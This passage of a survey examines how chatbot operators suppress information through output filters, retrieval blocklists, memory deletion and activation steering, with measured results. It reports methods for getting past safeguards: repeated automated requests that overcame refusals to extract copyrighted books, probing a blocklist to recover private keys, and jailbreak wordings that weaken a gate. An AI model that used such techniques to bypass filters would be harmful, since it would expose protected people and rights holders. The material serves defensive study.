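| Russian | 20% | 100% |

Both filters checked the user's question rather than the model's answer. But a chatbot usually answers in the language of the question, so an output filter trained only on English would probably have the same trouble.

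Pan and Wang's filter added about 45 milliseconds to the response time for general-knowledge questions, and 116 to 204 milliseconds when a question concerned a protected topic and the second stage had to run. It wrongly refused 3.1% of the general-knowledge questions. Two common types of jailbreak prompt had little effect on it, but neither was written by someone who had studied this filter.

Some answers also contain too little for a classifier to judge. In a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge used by Thaker and colleagues, the model output only a single letter, so they had to check the question instead. Bogen and colleagues make the broader point about suppression that no technical method can foresee what someone will do with an answer.

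### Deciding when to check

Chatbots usually display text as they generate it, so the operator has to decide when to run the filter. Running it on the complete answer provides the most context, but the user either has to wait for the answer or sees any offending text before the filter acts. Running it after every token lets it react immediately, but it then has to classify unfinished sentences.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to check a model's answer one sentence at a time. The system shows each sentence only after the classifier has passed it, but the model keeps writing during the check, so the user notices a delay mainly at the start. Across five collections of harmful and harmless answers, the classifier caught 90.5% of the harmful ones within two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.41% of the harmless ones. On complete answers, it scored 88.7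 on a combined accuracy measure, against 88.5 for the next-best system, so most of the gain comes from catching harmful answers sooner.

The same tests show that a classifier can do badly on unfinished text. One version of Qwen3Guard, an open model for this purpose, scored 95.3 on the complete answers in Yu and colleagues' own collection. When it was given the same collection sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.39% of the harmless answers at some point. GPT-5.5 flagged only 7.35%, but it caught fewer than a third of the harmful answers within two sentences. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes such errors to missing context, because the filter has to judge a sensitive but harmless passage before the rest of it is available. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes one way around this, a filter that estimates how harmful the likely continuations are. It stepped in on time more often than a comparable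 filter that waited for an explicit violation.

These classifiers look for broad categories of harm. A complaint about one person gives a developer far fewer examples to train on.

### Whole books from commercial systems

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested the safeguards of four commercial systems in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They chose thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. They gave each system a short piece of each book's opening and, if it continued the text correctly, kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok complied from the start. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, but the researchers got past the refusals by making many automated attempts.

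Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is deliberately strict. Software finds runs of words that the book and the output share in the same order. It joins runs with no more than two words between them and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. If $m$ is the number of matching words in those passages and $|B|$ is the number of words in the book, then

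$$\text{nv-recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}.$$

The score excludes words in the gaps, repeated passages and most passages in the wrong order, so it probably understates how much text the systems reproduced. As a control, the researchers also tried a novel published after all four systems' training data ended, and none of the systems could continue it.

The best-known results are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

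| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Attempts to get past the first refusal | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | None needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Most books yielded far less. Recall was 10% or lower in most experiments, and no system correctly continued the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel. But Claude reproduced nearly all of four books, including *1984*, which is in copyright in the United States. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% came to about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700. Each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen for that system, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using them to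 rank the companies.

The systems had safeguards. Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to documentation about reciting copyrighted material, which suggests an output filter. GPT-4.1 typically stopped at the end of the first chapter, though it sometimes granted a request it had refused earlier. Grok refused once, partway through *1984*. The researchers found settings that avoided Gemini's block and Claude's later refusals, and they could often send hundreds of requests without meeting any obstacle. An outsider can't always tell a filter's refusal from the model's own, so the researchers measured each system as a whole.

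Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days before publishing. On 29 November they noticed that Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems, though they did not say which. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released several newer models, which may behave differently.

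### What small error rates add up to

The book study shows why a filter's success rate on a single attempt can mislead. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.634,$$

or about 63%. A filter that stops 99.99% of attempts reaches the same odds after 10,000 tries, which was the most that Ahmed and colleagues allowed for each book. Their 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1 would fit systems that stopped roughly 99.6% and 99.98% of attempts, but with one success each these are very loose estimates.

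Real attempts to get past a filter are rarely independent. A filter that searches for a name will block the same sentence every time, but a person who learns from each refusal can do better than someone who guesses at random.

Mistakes in the other direction grow with the number of users. A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% sounds accurate, but over ten million harmless responses it blocks

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10{,}000.$$

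If the same traffic also included 100 responses that the filter should block, and it caught 99 of them, only about 1% of its blocks would be correct. At the 3.1% false-alarm rate that Pan and Wang measured on exam-style questions, the filter would wrongly block 310,000 responses. Everyday questions may be easier to classify than exam questions, so this figure is only a guide to scale. Raising the filter's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unwanted answers through.

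A list of names probably has a much lower overall rate, but its errors fall on the same people every time.

### How a blocklist gives away its names

A filter also reveals information when it blocks an answer. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, studied filters that stop a model from repeating its training data. If the system fails to produce a passage that it would otherwise repeat easily, the passage is probably in the protected data, whereas any passage it does produce cannot be. An outsider can therefore test guesses about the data, in some cases with almost perfect accuracy.

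Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on Copilot, using code that programmers had added to a popular project over several years. The filter reacted to much of the older code but to nothing added after October 2021, which revealed when GitHub had last collected training data. In an experiment with a public model, they used a filter to recover hundreds of private cryptographic keys from the training data. They found this can work even for keys the model has not memorised, so the filter can leak information that the model alone would not have revealed.

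A list of people's names is easier to probe, because anyone can ask a chatbot about a person. If the chat breaks at one name and works for others, that name is on the list, and many people will assume that person complained. With ChatGPT's filter, that assumption was right about Hood but apparently wrong about Zittrain. If someone wanted to be rid of a false accusation, the block may make strangers wonder what there was to hide. CNIL also warns that a blocklist can identify people who have objected.

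Scrambling the list, or storing it only as a Bloom filter, makes a stolen copy harder to read. It doesn't prevent this kind of test, which needs only the output filter's responses. A rule that covers all private individuals reveals much less, because it also withholds information about people who never complained, but it causes more false alarms.

### Why operators use filters anyway

Thaker and colleagues still make a good case for filters. When people can reach a model only through the operator's service, they see only its output, which a filter can control directly. Once the weights are public, changing the operator's own copy has no advantage over a filter, because neither affects the copies that other people hold.

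Filters also do less damage to the model's other abilities. Pan and Wang gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Their filter lowered its score from 79.6% to 27.1%, about what guessing would get, while its general-knowledge score fell from 74.7% to 73.1%. RMU, a well-known method that alters the model's internal signals through further training, left the biology score at 46.1% and cut the general-knowledge score to 59.9%.

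A filter can also return a fixed refusal, whereas Thaker and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to forget something were more likely to make up an answer. That is an advantage for a person in Holmen's position. The argument assumes that users are curious but honest and don't try to get around the filter. Most people who look up a stranger's name probably fit that description, but people who want a free copy of a novel may not.

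Output filters are also quick to deploy. An operator can add a name to a list as soon as it can update its software, and can add a book to a Bloom filter without changing the model. Pan and Wang's system generates its rules from examples, with no training. A classifier takes longer because the operator has to collect examples first. All of these are quick enough for an interim measure, and Thaker and colleagues suggest using prompts, a related kind of guardrail, to hide data until the operator can fine-tune the model.

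Most filters are just as easy to undo, because the operator only has to delete the name or the rule. An ordinary Bloom filter is an exception because its entries share bits, so the operator has to rebuild the filter to remove one. Easy reversal is useful when a filter blocks the wrong person, but it also means the protection lasts only as long as the operator chooses to keep it.

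## Does blocking a source from retrieval stop the answer?

A retrieval blocklist stops an answer only if the answer depends on the blocked source alone. The same fact may also be in a copy of the source, a cache, a saved note or the model's weights, which the blocklist doesn't cover.

### From document to prompt

Engineers call the usual arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into chunks, which often overlap slightly so that a sentence near a boundary keeps some context. A small model then converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The index stores each embedding with a pointer to its source.

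When a question arrives, the small model makes an embedding $q$ of it too. With every list scaled to length one, the similarity between the question and chunk $j$, whose embedding is $u_j$, is

$$s_j = q^\top u_j = \sum_i q_i\,u_{j,i},$$

which reaches 1 when the two lists are identical. The system ranks the chunks by this score, sometimes mixed with a keyword score, and copies the top few into the prompt next to the question. The model writes its answer from that prompt. To save money, the operator may serve a cached answer to the next person with a similar question.

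An operator can apply a blocklist at several of these steps.

| Step | What the blocklist does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | Stops the crawler from fetching a listed address | Copies collected earlier; the same text at another address |
| Splitting and embedding | Skips listed sources | Chunks and embeddings made before the listing |
| Searching and ranking | Drops listed sources from the results | Other pages that quote or paraphrase them |
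| Filling the prompt | Checks each passage a last time | Text from the user, from saved memory or from another tool |
| Serving a cached answer | Nothing, unless the operator clears the cache | Answers written before the listing |

Filtering at the search step takes effect immediately, but it can leave the model with too little material. If three of the top five chunks come from a blocked source, only two reach the prompt. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that avoids this by fetching two to three times as many candidates as it needs and discarding the blocked ones.

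An operator who rents a search service may have no access to its index. *C²U in RAG* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that instead alters the question's embedding, turning it away from an unwanted topic by at most 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). This limits the change in any chunk's score to $2\sin(0.1) \approx 0.2$. Ordinary searches did not get worse, but the suppression was weak. Across five datasets, the share of questions on the unwanted topic that still brought an unwanted document into the top five fell only from 94.7% to 90.5%. A filter with access to the documents' labels reduced that share by 10.75 percentage points. One rival method reduced it by 48 points, but on film reviews it also made unwanted documents appear more often in unrelated searches.

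### Blocking an address and deleting a document

Blocking an article's exact web address leaves any print version, archived version or mirror on another site available. Blocking the newspaper's whole domain also blocks the print version, but it blocks every other article on that domain too.

Deleting the document from the store leaves its chunks, embeddings and cached answers to clear. Xu and colleagues list a separate check for each, such as running test searches against the rebuilt index and repeating old questions while the cache is still full. They also warn that a restored backup can bring the document back. The next crawl can do the same if the page is still online and its address isn't blocked, so an operator needs to both delete the document and block the address to keep it out.

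Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results, provide a small public example of a stale copy. In November 2024, the search consultant Lily Ray noticed an AI Overview quoting a page whose owner had told crawlers not to access it, though the ordinary results no longer showed the page's text. Another consultant, Glenn Gabe, found AI Overviews citing sites that Google had penalised and dropped from its results. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* (2024), Gabe's example disappeared later the same day and Ray's after about 24 hours.

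Search Engine Roundtable later reported that the delay, which had sometimes lasted a few days, seemed to be over. Gabe had checked a site that Google had just delisted and found no trace of it in AI Overviews or in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. That is one tester's observation of one site, and the report includes no explanation from Google. An incorrect setting by the site's owner can also look like a delay. For owners whose content still appears, the first step on Google's help page is to check that Google's crawler can see the restriction, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Troubleshooting On Blocking Content From AI Mode & AI Overviews* (2025).

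Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* has since announced a test of a more direct control for owners, a switch that keeps a whole site out of its AI search features. PPC Land's *explaining ai overviews* dates the test to June 2026 and reports that changes take one to two days to spread. Page-level controls are not due until March 2027, and the switch does not stop Google from training models on the content. The switch is of little use to someone named in a single newspaper article, because only the newspaper can turn it on, and doing so would also remove everything else it publishes from the AI features.

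### Neighbouring entries

Even a complete deletion can leave enough nearby material to rebuild the answer. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, measured this on an unusual kind of model trained to look facts up in a database and keep as few as possible in its weights. The database stores facts as three-part entries, such as "Geri Halliwell, famous for, Spice Girls". They deleted each fact along with all its aliases, then asked the model for it with and without the database connected, for a total of 12,228 pairs of tests.

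With the database disconnected, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With it connected, the rate depended on what else the database contained. It was 0.7% for the database released with the model and 3.7% for a plain one that the researchers built. They also built one with extra entries that led to the same answer. For instance, an entry saying that the seat of the United States government is Washington remains after the entry for the country's capital is deleted. With this database, the rate reached 13.6%, compared with about 33% correct answers before any deletion. The wording of the question affected the rate less than the contents of the database did.

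This is good evidence that a search can reconstruct a fact from related information, but the 0.11% figure is specific to a model designed to store few facts. An ordinary chatbot stores far more in its weights, so without search it may give the answer just as easily, or invent a worse one. ChatGPT, for example, stopped producing the false murder story about Holmen when it gained web search.

### Recovery through tools

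Many chatbots now work as agents that can call tools such as web search or a database and decide over several steps what to do next. An operator may block a source in one tool but leave it available through another. Similarly, a model whose weights have been changed so that it no longer produces a fact unaided can still look the fact up.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* with facts about 100 famous people and with the Harry Potter books. They first applied a common approximate unlearning method that lowers the probability of the original answers. Then they gave the treated model web search and a local database that covered the same material. The score for the famous people is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply in the right order, and the Harry Potter score comes from a separate benchmark. A lower score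 on either means less recovery.

The second stage of the treatment was meant to stop the model from searching for the fact. Training used simulated conversations with tools, and another model scored each complete attempt. A refusal that revealed nothing received +1, a risky search that revealed nothing received −0.5, and an answer that revealed the fact received −2. The training also included ordinary questions with their own rewards, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything or avoid tools altogether.

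| Model and material | Untreated, no tools | First stage, no tools | First stage, with tools | Both stages, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, famous people | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, famous people | 49.3 | 35.1 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, famous people | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B, Harry Potter | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Harry Potter | 17.7 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

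For the famous people, every treated model scored higher with tools than it originally had without them. In a control run, the smallest treated model scored 45.8 in the agent software with its tools disabled, so nearly all of the rise to 68.6 came from the tools.

The second stage closed most of the gap but had limits. The smallest model's score on related facts that it should have kept fell from 60.6 to 55.8. Prompts that ordered the agent to search before answering raised its recovery score from 47.5 to 59.6. With the first stage alone, these prompts raised the score to 89.9. Replacing the search tools with others of the same type made little difference.

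In one logged conversation, the first-stage model was asked where Stephen King was born. It searched, reported that it had found nothing specific, and then gave the correct city "based on general knowledge". That answer apparently came from its weights, although the score attributes it to the tools. In another conversation, a model that had been through both stages named Ramsey Campbell as the author of a collection by H. P. Lovecraft. The score counts this as successful forgetting, but a person with a complaint about false statements would see a new false statement.

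When a search engine returns a public fact from a public page, the fact comes from the page rather than the model, and Chen, Liu and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They have in mind a developer who releases a model's weights and cannot control which tools other people attach. An operator that runs its own service, however, can block the source in each tool.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, got less clear results with invented authors. They measured how far the words in six treated models' answers overlapped with the correct ones. Adding a search tool cut the average score for forgotten authors, where lower is better, from 29.7% to 12.9%. But it also halved the score for authors the models should have remembered, and one family of models often returned nothing. The researchers accept that these results provide little evidence about recovery through tools.

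They also gave the models a store of saved notes, and the score for forgotten authors rose in five of the six. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restored access to the forgotten facts. But according to a caption in the same paper, the store held no record of those authors. If so, the notes may only have helped the models phrase their answers more like the expected ones.

### Backflow between memory and weights

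An agent that keeps notes can undo a deletion by itself, which Wang and colleagues call *backflow*. Suppose an operator deletes a patient's record from the agent's memory, but the model's weights still hold traces of the information. If a later question leads the model to reveal it, the agent saves the conversation, and the record is back in memory, where any search can find it. Information can also return from memory to the weights, when a developer removes it from the weights and then trains the model further on conversations in which the agent had read the old notes.

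Wang and colleagues' remedy cleans the memory before changing the weights, so that the training does not run on text that still includes the deleted material. The system first puts the deleted notes on a blocklist, which takes effect immediately. It then finds the affected summaries using a graph that records which notes each summary came from. It deletes the summaries that no other notes support and marks the rest as out of date. Once the blocklist passes 100 entries, the system rebuilds the index. A short round of further training then pushes the model's answers about the deleted material towards those of a model with random weights.

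In a test on a medical agent with 2,000 saved entries, researchers deleted 100 exam questions and their answers. Searches of the agent's memory found these items every time before the deletion and never afterwards. The agent still answered 73.0% of the questions correctly, down from 89.3%. Accuracy was 74.3% when the deletion was applied only to the weights and 85.7% when it was applied only to the memory.

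The 73% probably overstates how much of the deleted information remained, because a model with general medical knowledge can work out many exam answers. In a related test on a different set of exam questions, the researchers rebuilt the memory from scratch without the deleted items, and the agent still got 72% right. These figures measure what the agent could still answer after the deletion, not how often an agent writes a deleted fact back, which is the distinctive danger of backflow.

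*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests whether a deleted fact can resurface. After the deletion, an auditor that can only converse with the agent tries to reconstruct the fact. The system may then write the auditor's answer to memory. A new session keeps that memory but not the earlier conversation, and another question tests whether the deleted fact affects the agent again.

Summaries can preserve a fact independently of the model's weights, as they did in the audit of planted strings. The same audit, *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found that summarising conversations protects privacy to a degree, because summaries drop many details. When an agent using the Gemma model stored summaries of key facts instead of full conversations, the share of planted strings that the researchers could extract fell from 73% to 29%, while the agent's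 useful recall fell by only about five points.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried three fixes for summaries that had kept a string: rewriting them from the cleaned records, purging the string from every layer, and replacing it with a redaction mark. They report that all three reduced extraction to zero, but Xu and colleagues say in their survey that rewriting only halves it. The test counted only exact copies of random strings, so it would have missed a summary that still mentioned someone's illness in different words.

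### Fetching a correction

An operator can also suppress or correct an answer by adding a document for retrieval instead of blocking one. The operator writes a note, such as an instruction not to discuss a certain person's address, and stores it so that related questions retrieve it. The system then adds the note to the prompt, and the model follows it if the method works. *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) (2024)* uses this approach and calls it unlearning. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method steers the model's replies with retrieved knowledge and leaves its weights unchanged, so it is a form of suppression. It suits companies that build on someone else's model and cannot access its weights.

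An older design called SERAC stores corrections in a separate memory. When a correction applies to a question, a second model uses it to answer, and the main model handles everything else. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, group SERAC with other add-ons that are efficient and easy to reverse but leave the original weights intact.

When the complaint is about a false statement, a fetched correction has an advantage over a filter because the user gets the right answer instead of an error message. But it can fail in more ways. The search may miss the correction if the question uses a nickname or another language, and the model may ignore the correction or quote it. If someone switches retrieval off, the old answer can return at once. Raeesi and Roed's model, by contrast, lost its facts without retrieval because they were stored in the database. Before relying on either arrangement,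 an operator needs to know which parts of its service run without search, including the version it sells to other developers.

### One delisted article

Suppose a local newspaper reported in 2015 that police had charged a pharmacist with theft. A court later acquitted him, and the paper has now asked search engines to drop the article. A chatbot's operator blocks the article's address too. The chatbot puts the two best-matching passages in the prompt, and before the block its ranking for the pharmacist's name looked like this (the scores are invented):

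| Passage | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| The newspaper article | 0.88 |
| A blog that quotes its opening paragraphs | 0.85 |
| A report of the acquittal | 0.79 |
| The pharmacy's opening hours | 0.61 |

At first the model receives the article and the blog, and writes that police charged him with theft. Blocking the article moves the other passages up a place, so the model now receives the blog and the acquittal report. A reasonable answer would then be that a court cleared him of theft, which still reveals the charge but is fairer than the first answer.

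If the pharmacist wants no mention of the charge, the operator can block the blog as well. Retrieval then returns the acquittal report, which necessarily mentions the charge, and the opening hours. Blocking this third source leaves only the opening hours, but it can make the answer worse. The model was trained on the original article, and its weights hold something like a one-line summary, that the pharmacist was involved in a theft case. Without the acquittal in the prompt, the model may repeat that summary or state that he was convicted.

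A person who wants accuracy is better off if the operator stops after the first or second block and makes sure the acquittal report always reaches the prompt. Someone who wants silence also needs an output filter. In either case, the operator has to clear the cached answers and deal with the saved notes of any user who asked about the pharmacist earlier, because a note such as "asked about a pharmacist accused of theft" can bring the charge back into a later conversation.

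### Speed and reversal

A block at the search step works as soon as the operator updates the list, because the system only has to check each candidate's source against it. Clearing a cache can be just as quick. Rebuilding an index takes longer, since the work grows with the number of entries, and operators may batch the changes, as Wang and colleagues do. When a website's owner makes the change and another company has to pick it up, reported delays range from hours to a few days. Changing the model's weights took Chen, Liu and colleagues about 50 minutes for the first stage and two hours for the second, on one server and with a model of four billion weights, much smaller than commercial models.

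Blocks and fetched corrections are easy to reverse because the operator only has to delete a line or a note. If the index still holds the blocked source's embeddings, the old answer can return with the next question once the block is gone. Easy reversal makes a block a good interim measure, but a mistaken update or a move to a new search supplier can also lift it accidentally. Something similar may have happened when Copilot's old answers about Bernklau returned after three days. Deletion is harder to undo because the operator has to import the document again and recompute its embeddings. A purge of an agent's memory may be permanent if nobody kept a backup, and the user then loses whatever else the purged summaries contained.

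## Can activation steering hold back a fact?

Activation steering can hold back a broad topic such as hazardous biology with little damage to other answers, as long as it switches on only for relevant questions. The evidence that it can hold back a single fact about one person is much weaker. Steering changes the model's internal calculations, so only someone who runs the model can use it. Output filters and retrieval blocklists act instead on the text that leaves or enters the model.

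### What there is to steer

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called activations, typically a few thousand, which each layer updates and passes on. Unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one question to the next, activations exist only while the model is processing a particular text.

A list of numbers can also describe a point in space, and many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. For example, a question about viruses moves the point in a different direction than a question about French grammar does. Steering pushes against the direction for a topic, so it depends on the model representing that topic along a fairly consistent direction.

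### Three ways to change an activation

Let $h$ be the activation at one layer and $v$ a direction associated with the unwanted topic. The simplest method adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value pushes the activation away from the topic. The push is the same size whether or not the activation is related to the topic.

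Projection removes only what is there. If $v$ has length one, then $v \cdot h$ measures how far the activation extends in that direction, and the method subtracts that much:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Take an activation of just two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $v \cdot h = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, so

$$h' = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

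The result has no component along $v$, because $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$. Addition with $\alpha = -2$ would have given the same result here. But for the activation $(4, -3)$, the product $v \cdot h$ is already zero, so projection leaves it unchanged, while addition needlessly moves it to $(2.8, -4.6)$.

The third method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe each activation as a sum of a few items from a large catalogue. The items are called features, and each has its own direction $v_i$:

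$$h = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon.$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for most features on any given token, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. People can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. To suppress a topic, an operator "clamps" a related feature $j$, replacing its strength with a fixed value $-c$. If the rest of the sum stays the same, the activation becomes

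$$h' = h - (f_j + c)\,v_j.$$

With $c = 0$ the feature simply disappears from the sum. A larger $c$ pushes the activation out the other side.

### Finding the direction

An autoencoder supplies ready-made directions. Otherwise, the usual approach is to compare prompts. The operator runs the model on one set of prompts about the topic and another set about something else, records the activations at the same layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

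$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{topic}} - \bar{h}_{\text{comparison}}.$$

*MLLMEraser* (2025) uses such a difference for models that handle both images and text, contrasting examples in which the model recalls the knowledge with examples in which it does not.

If an operator compared questions about a singer with recipes, the difference in activations would mostly capture what questions about people have in common. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares prompts about one person mainly with prompts about other people. Some of the prompts ask for a fact directly, while others ask for confirmation or include a false claim.

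A single direction cannot work for everyone who complains. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) points out that the average over a growing number of people approaches the average for people in general, so the difference between the two averages shrinks towards zero. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by sorting the material into groups of similar documents and storing one direction for each group. The method also applies the projection formula to each direction to remove whatever it shares with material the model should keep. It then rescales the steered activation to its original length, because a change in length can disturb later layers.

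### Why steering needs a gate

Even a well-chosen direction overlaps with things the model needs for other answers. Turani and colleagues measured this on TOFU, the collection of questions about invented authors, using a utility score from 0 to 1 that covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. When they steered every answer with a single direction, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.00 for a Llama model with one billion weights and from 0.67 to 0.52 for a model with three billion.

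*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes a similar failure. As the steering grew stronger, scores on hazardous knowledge and general knowledge either both stayed the same or both dropped. But that experiment used a direction that affected how truthful the model's answers were, so it is weaker evidence about a direction chosen for the hazardous topic.

The remedy is a gate that turns steering on only for certain questions. In the design that Turani and colleagues tested, a small separate model turns each question into an embedding, and the system compares it with the stored groups. If the similarity reaches 0.55, the system steers. Otherwise, the original model answers unchanged. With the gate and the separate directions, the two Llama models kept their utility scores of 0.60 and 0.67.

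Like an output filter, a gate can miss questions it should catch and switch on for questions it should ignore. The tested gate switched on for 86% of plain questions about the authors it was meant to suppress and for 1% of unrelated questions. When questions about those authors used common jailbreak wordings, the rate fell from 86% to 74%. Whenever the gate stays off, the user gets the original model with all its knowledge intact.

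Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, put limits on the damage from such mistakes. Suppose the intervention always works once the gate switches it on. Let $\epsilon_f$ be the share of relevant cases that the gate misses and $\epsilon_r$ the share of unrelated cases in which it switches on by mistake. Then

$$\text{average leakage} \leq \epsilon_f L_{\max}, \qquad \text{average damage} \leq \epsilon_r U_{\max},$$

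where $L_{\max}$ and $U_{\max}$ are the worst possible leakage and damage in a single case. The assumption that the intervention always works is a generous one for steering, which can change an activation and still leave the right answer in place.

### Holding back a topic

In October 2024, sparse autoencoders did not look promising for holding back facts. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested two small Gemma models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. In one case study, they asked a model about antibiotic resistance in bats and adjusted a feature that responded to text about evolution and natural selection. Without the adjustment, the model gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, but setting it to about −20 made the model equally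 sure of a wrong answer.

That fix was not very robust either. When the researchers shuffled the four answer options into all 24 orders, the clamp worked for 19 of them. To cover more of the test, they had to clamp ten or more features at once. This suppressed about as much as RMU, the method that alters internal signals through further training, but it harmed unrelated multiple-choice answers more.

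Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the direction mattered by pushing the activation in a random direction whenever a biology feature became active. This suppressed much less than the clamp in the newer Gemma model but worked just as well in the older one, which suggests that the clamp may simply have disrupted the older model whenever biology came up.

Farrell and colleagues clamped a chosen feature at each token where it was active. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) added a gate based on the whole text. The gate measures the share of tokens that activate at least one of the chosen features, and clamps the features only if that share exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that about 5% of ordinary Wikipedia passages would exceed it.

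The test used 522 hazardous-biology questions that Gemma 2 with two billion weights had answered correctly in every order of the options, so its starting score was 100%. The gated clamp reduced the score to 29.6%; guessing would give 25%. RMU reduced it to 50.0%, and the older clamp without a gate reduced it to 59.2%. On general-knowledge questions chosen the same way, the score fell only from 100% to 99.3%.

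Li and colleagues train a simple classifier on how strongly autoencoder features activate while the model writes, including how often each feature is active and how strong it gets in the first 64 tokens. When the classifier detects the unwanted topic, the system answers "I don't know." This is steering only in a loose sense, because the system reads the activations but doesn't change them. It is closer to an output filter that uses the activations to decide when to replace the answer.

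The table compares these methods and includes a test of Turani and colleagues' method on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Scores for news articles measure overlap with the expected text, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Method and model | Material to hold back | Its score, before and after | Score on other material, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated clamp, Gemma 2 2B | Hazardous biology | 100% to 29.6% | 100% to 99.3% |
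| Gated clamp, Gemma 2 2B | News articles, facts | 29.5 to 0.4 | 26.8 to 25.7 |
| Gated clamp, Gemma 2 2B | News articles, exact wording | 21.2 to 11.8 | 26.8 to 25.7 |
| Gated steering, Zephyr 7B | Hazardous cybersecurity | 43.1% to 26.5% | 58.9% to 58.1% |
| Gated "I don't know", DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Hazardous cybersecurity | 32.8% to 0% | 36.0% to 35.5% |
| Gated "I don't know", Gemma 3 1B | Hazardous cybersecurity | 32.2% to 0% | 35.9% to 34.5% |

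The zero scores show that the system reliably declines to answer, which is useful, but they are limited evidence that it can suppress knowledge. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so these two very small models knew little about the subject to begin with.

Turani and colleagues ran the same news test on a different model and compared that model with one trained without the articles. The model trained without them still scored 33.1 on the facts, presumably because it could learn or guess them from other sources, while the steered model scored 0.7. Steering therefore suppressed more than removing the articles would have. The model trained without the articles also scored 20.8 for exact wording, so the 11.8 left by the gated clamp may not reflect copying.

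Some of the damage to other answers occurred because the gate responded to style. Li and colleagues traced several false alarms to features that respond to phrases like "The correct answer is", which were common in the cybersecurity examples. As a result, the system also intervened on a harmless arithmetic question. A gate built from a handful of complaint letters could easily have the same problem.

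Li and colleagues also tried repeated sampling, reworded prompts and further fine-tuning, and never recovered more than 0.25% of the answers. Muhamed and colleagues found less lasting protection. They fine-tuned the untreated model on the biology questions themselves and then switched on the clamp. The model's score with the clamp on rose gradually with the amount of fine-tuning. An operator that sells fine-tuning would have to recheck its steering on customers' versions of the model.

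### Holding back a fact about one person

A topic like biology is a broad target, with thousands of examples and many features for an operator to use. A tendency to refuse is also broad, since the model uses it for many kinds of questions. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a feature in Gemma 2 that becomes active when the model does not recognise a name. Strengthening it made the two-billion-weight version decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar players, films, songs and cities. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the opposite feature, for names the model recognises, led it to make up facts about a player who did not exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

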